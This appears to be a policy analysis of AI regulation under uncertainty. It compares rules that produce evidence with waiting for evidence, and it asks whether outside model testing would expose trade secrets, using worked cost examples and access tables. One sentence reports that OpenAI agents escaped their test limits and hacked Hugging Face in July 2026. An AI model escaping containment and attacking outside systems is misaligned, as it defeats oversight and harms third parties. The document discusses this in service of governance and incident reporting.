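Even with better checking, officials will still face claims that nobody can confirm yet. Casper and colleagues argue that demanding strong evidence before acting can be a way to delay. They compare a 1965 statement by a cancer doctor, who told Congress it should not act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", with a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed California's SB 1047. The wording is strikingly similar, but this does not show that the motives were the same. People who ask for evidence are also sometimes right that there isn't any.

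The better argument is that officials who wait for evidence may wait a long time if nothing changes, because companies choose what to disclose and researchers tend to study what they can easily measure. Common legal advice also warns firms against writing down dangers, because the documents could help an opponent in court.

Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. "Substantive" regulation limits what developers may do, such as releasing a certain model. "Process" regulation governs how they work, for example by requiring them to register large models, assess risks, report incidents or pay for an independent assessment. They accept that limited knowledge can justify postponing substantive rules, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules. By their count in February 2025, the EU fully met nine of the 15 process goals they list, and the UK met one, by having an AI Security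 Institute.

The International Center for Law & Economics, a US think tank generally sceptical of new regulation, argues instead that waiting has value because more information becomes available in the meantime. It says that a government that acts early may impose costs it would have avoided had it known more, and that rules are hard to repeal.

An invented example shows what each side has to assume. A testing rule would cost society 10 units and prevent all harm from a certain kind of model. An official thinks there is a 30% chance that these models are dangerous. If they are, having no rule would cause 50 units of harm, 10 of them in the first year. The official can decide now or in a year.

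| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Adopt the testing rule now | 10 |
| Never adopt it | 15 |
| Wait a year, with a 20% chance that the truth becomes clear | 11.6 |
| Wait a year with a disclosure rule that costs 1 and raises that chance to 80% | 8.4 |

Waiting causes 3 units of expected harm during the first year. If the truth becomes clear, the official adopts the rule only if the models are dangerous, which adds 3 units on average. If the truth stays unclear, the official adopts the rule anyway, which adds 10. Waiting without a disclosure rule is therefore better than acting immediately only if the chance of a clear answer is above about 43%.

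Supporters of waiting must assume that good information will arrive without a rule to produce it, that little irreversible harm will happen first, and that the government will act promptly once it has that information. If 40 of the 50 units of harm occurred in the first year, the expected harm from waiting would be 12 units, and even perfect evidence would come too late. But if the rule cost 20 units instead of 10, waiting would be the better choice even with only a 20% chance of a clear answer.

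Supporters of evidence-seeking rules must assume that disclosure puts little burden on companies, that companies will report honestly and that somebody in government can understand the reports. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registering too many companies "practically negligible", which is plausible for a form but less obvious for independent risk assessments. They reply that the largest developers have already promised to do much of this work, but smaller companies may not have.

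The two camps are closer than they appear. The 2024 article that Casper and colleagues criticise demanded a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policy. Its first author, Rishi Bommasani, was also a lead writer of the California report, which recommends rules that generate evidence and cites Casper and colleagues. Most of the remaining disagreement is about blocking releases and punishing developers. Compulsory outside testing is hard to classify because it is a process rule if the developer only has to publish the result, but a substantive one if a bad result stops the release.

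Recent events partly support both sides. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their test limits and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Governments learned something from this without a new law, but it took a real attack, and Onwurah still had to ask the minister by letter what reporting requirements applied to such incidents.

### Would outside testing expose trade secrets?

Google's German subsidiary told ministers in 2025 that compulsory outside assessment could expose intellectual property. Other opponents say that every outsider with access is another target for thieves. An official could check whether testing before release would expose trade secrets or create security risks.

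**Ask for the source and the conditions.** The official asks the company which secret is at risk, what access would reveal it, whether a tester has ever leaked one and how confident the company is. The answer depends heavily on the kind of access:

| Access | Trade secrets at risk | Security risk |
|---|---|---|
| Typing questions to the finished model | Few, apart from the model's existence and abilities | Low |
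| The same, with safeguards switched off | Few | A stolen login would open an unprotected model |
| Training records and internal documents | Many | Moderate |
| The model's weights | Nearly everything in the model itself | Severe, because nobody can recall a stolen copy |

A submission that says only "outside testing" treats all four rows as if they were the last.

Officials should ask what each party stands to gain. A developer that objects to testing may want to avoid the cost or a bad result. A firm that sells assessments gains customers if the government rejects the objection. Officials should also ask where the testers used to work and whether they may join a rival afterwards, since people can take secrets to a new job without stealing any files.

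Governments can publish a company's claim and invite replies. Assessors can describe how they protect clients' data, and security firms can dispute how likely a theft is. Medicines regulators have relevant experience because drug companies give them confidential manufacturing details. If a company cannot explain its objection without revealing a trade secret, it can send a confidential annex. Casper and colleagues suggest the same arrangement for safety documents, with redacted copies for the public and full copies for the authorities. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from published documents but requires them to describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

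The official should ask the company's head of security, not its head of policy, how many people can already access the model. Suppose 2,000 employees and contractors have access and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking it in a year. The chance of at least one leak is about 18.1%. Adding ten testers with the same chance of leaking it would raise the total to about 18.2%. Where the testers work matters more than how many there are, because the added risk could be far larger if they copy the weights to their own poorly protected network.

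The official should also ask what the company has allowed before. Anthropic, for example, let METR study its internal research but redacted much of the key evidence. This suggests a company can tolerate outsiders seeing its secrets, at least when it chooses them and controls what they publish, but it doesn't show that the company could tolerate every assessor a government might appoint.

Governments could test the objection with a trial. The AI Security Institute could test one model on the developer's premises and another, with safeguards off, through a remote connection, while a separate team tries to steal a harmless planted file from the testers. A successful theft would give the objection real support, but a failed attempt would tell the official only about this team, since a hostile government would have more time and money. An EU official could also ask the scientific panel which tests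 need the weights.

**Write down the decision.** If the evidence turned out as the table of access suggests, the public record might read:

| Part of the claim | Decision | Reason | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning the model exposes trade secrets | Rejected | Customers will see similar answers after release | An example of a design secret recovered this way |
| Testing with safeguards off creates a security risk | Accepted in part | A stolen login would be dangerous, but testers can work on the premises | A successful theft in a trial on the premises |
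| Handing over weights creates a security risk | Accepted | The harm from a theft would be permanent | Proof that a test needs the weights and can run inside the developer's own systems |

The government could then require testing by outsiders on the developer's premises, without moving the weights. If a company still objected, it would have to say which row was wrong.
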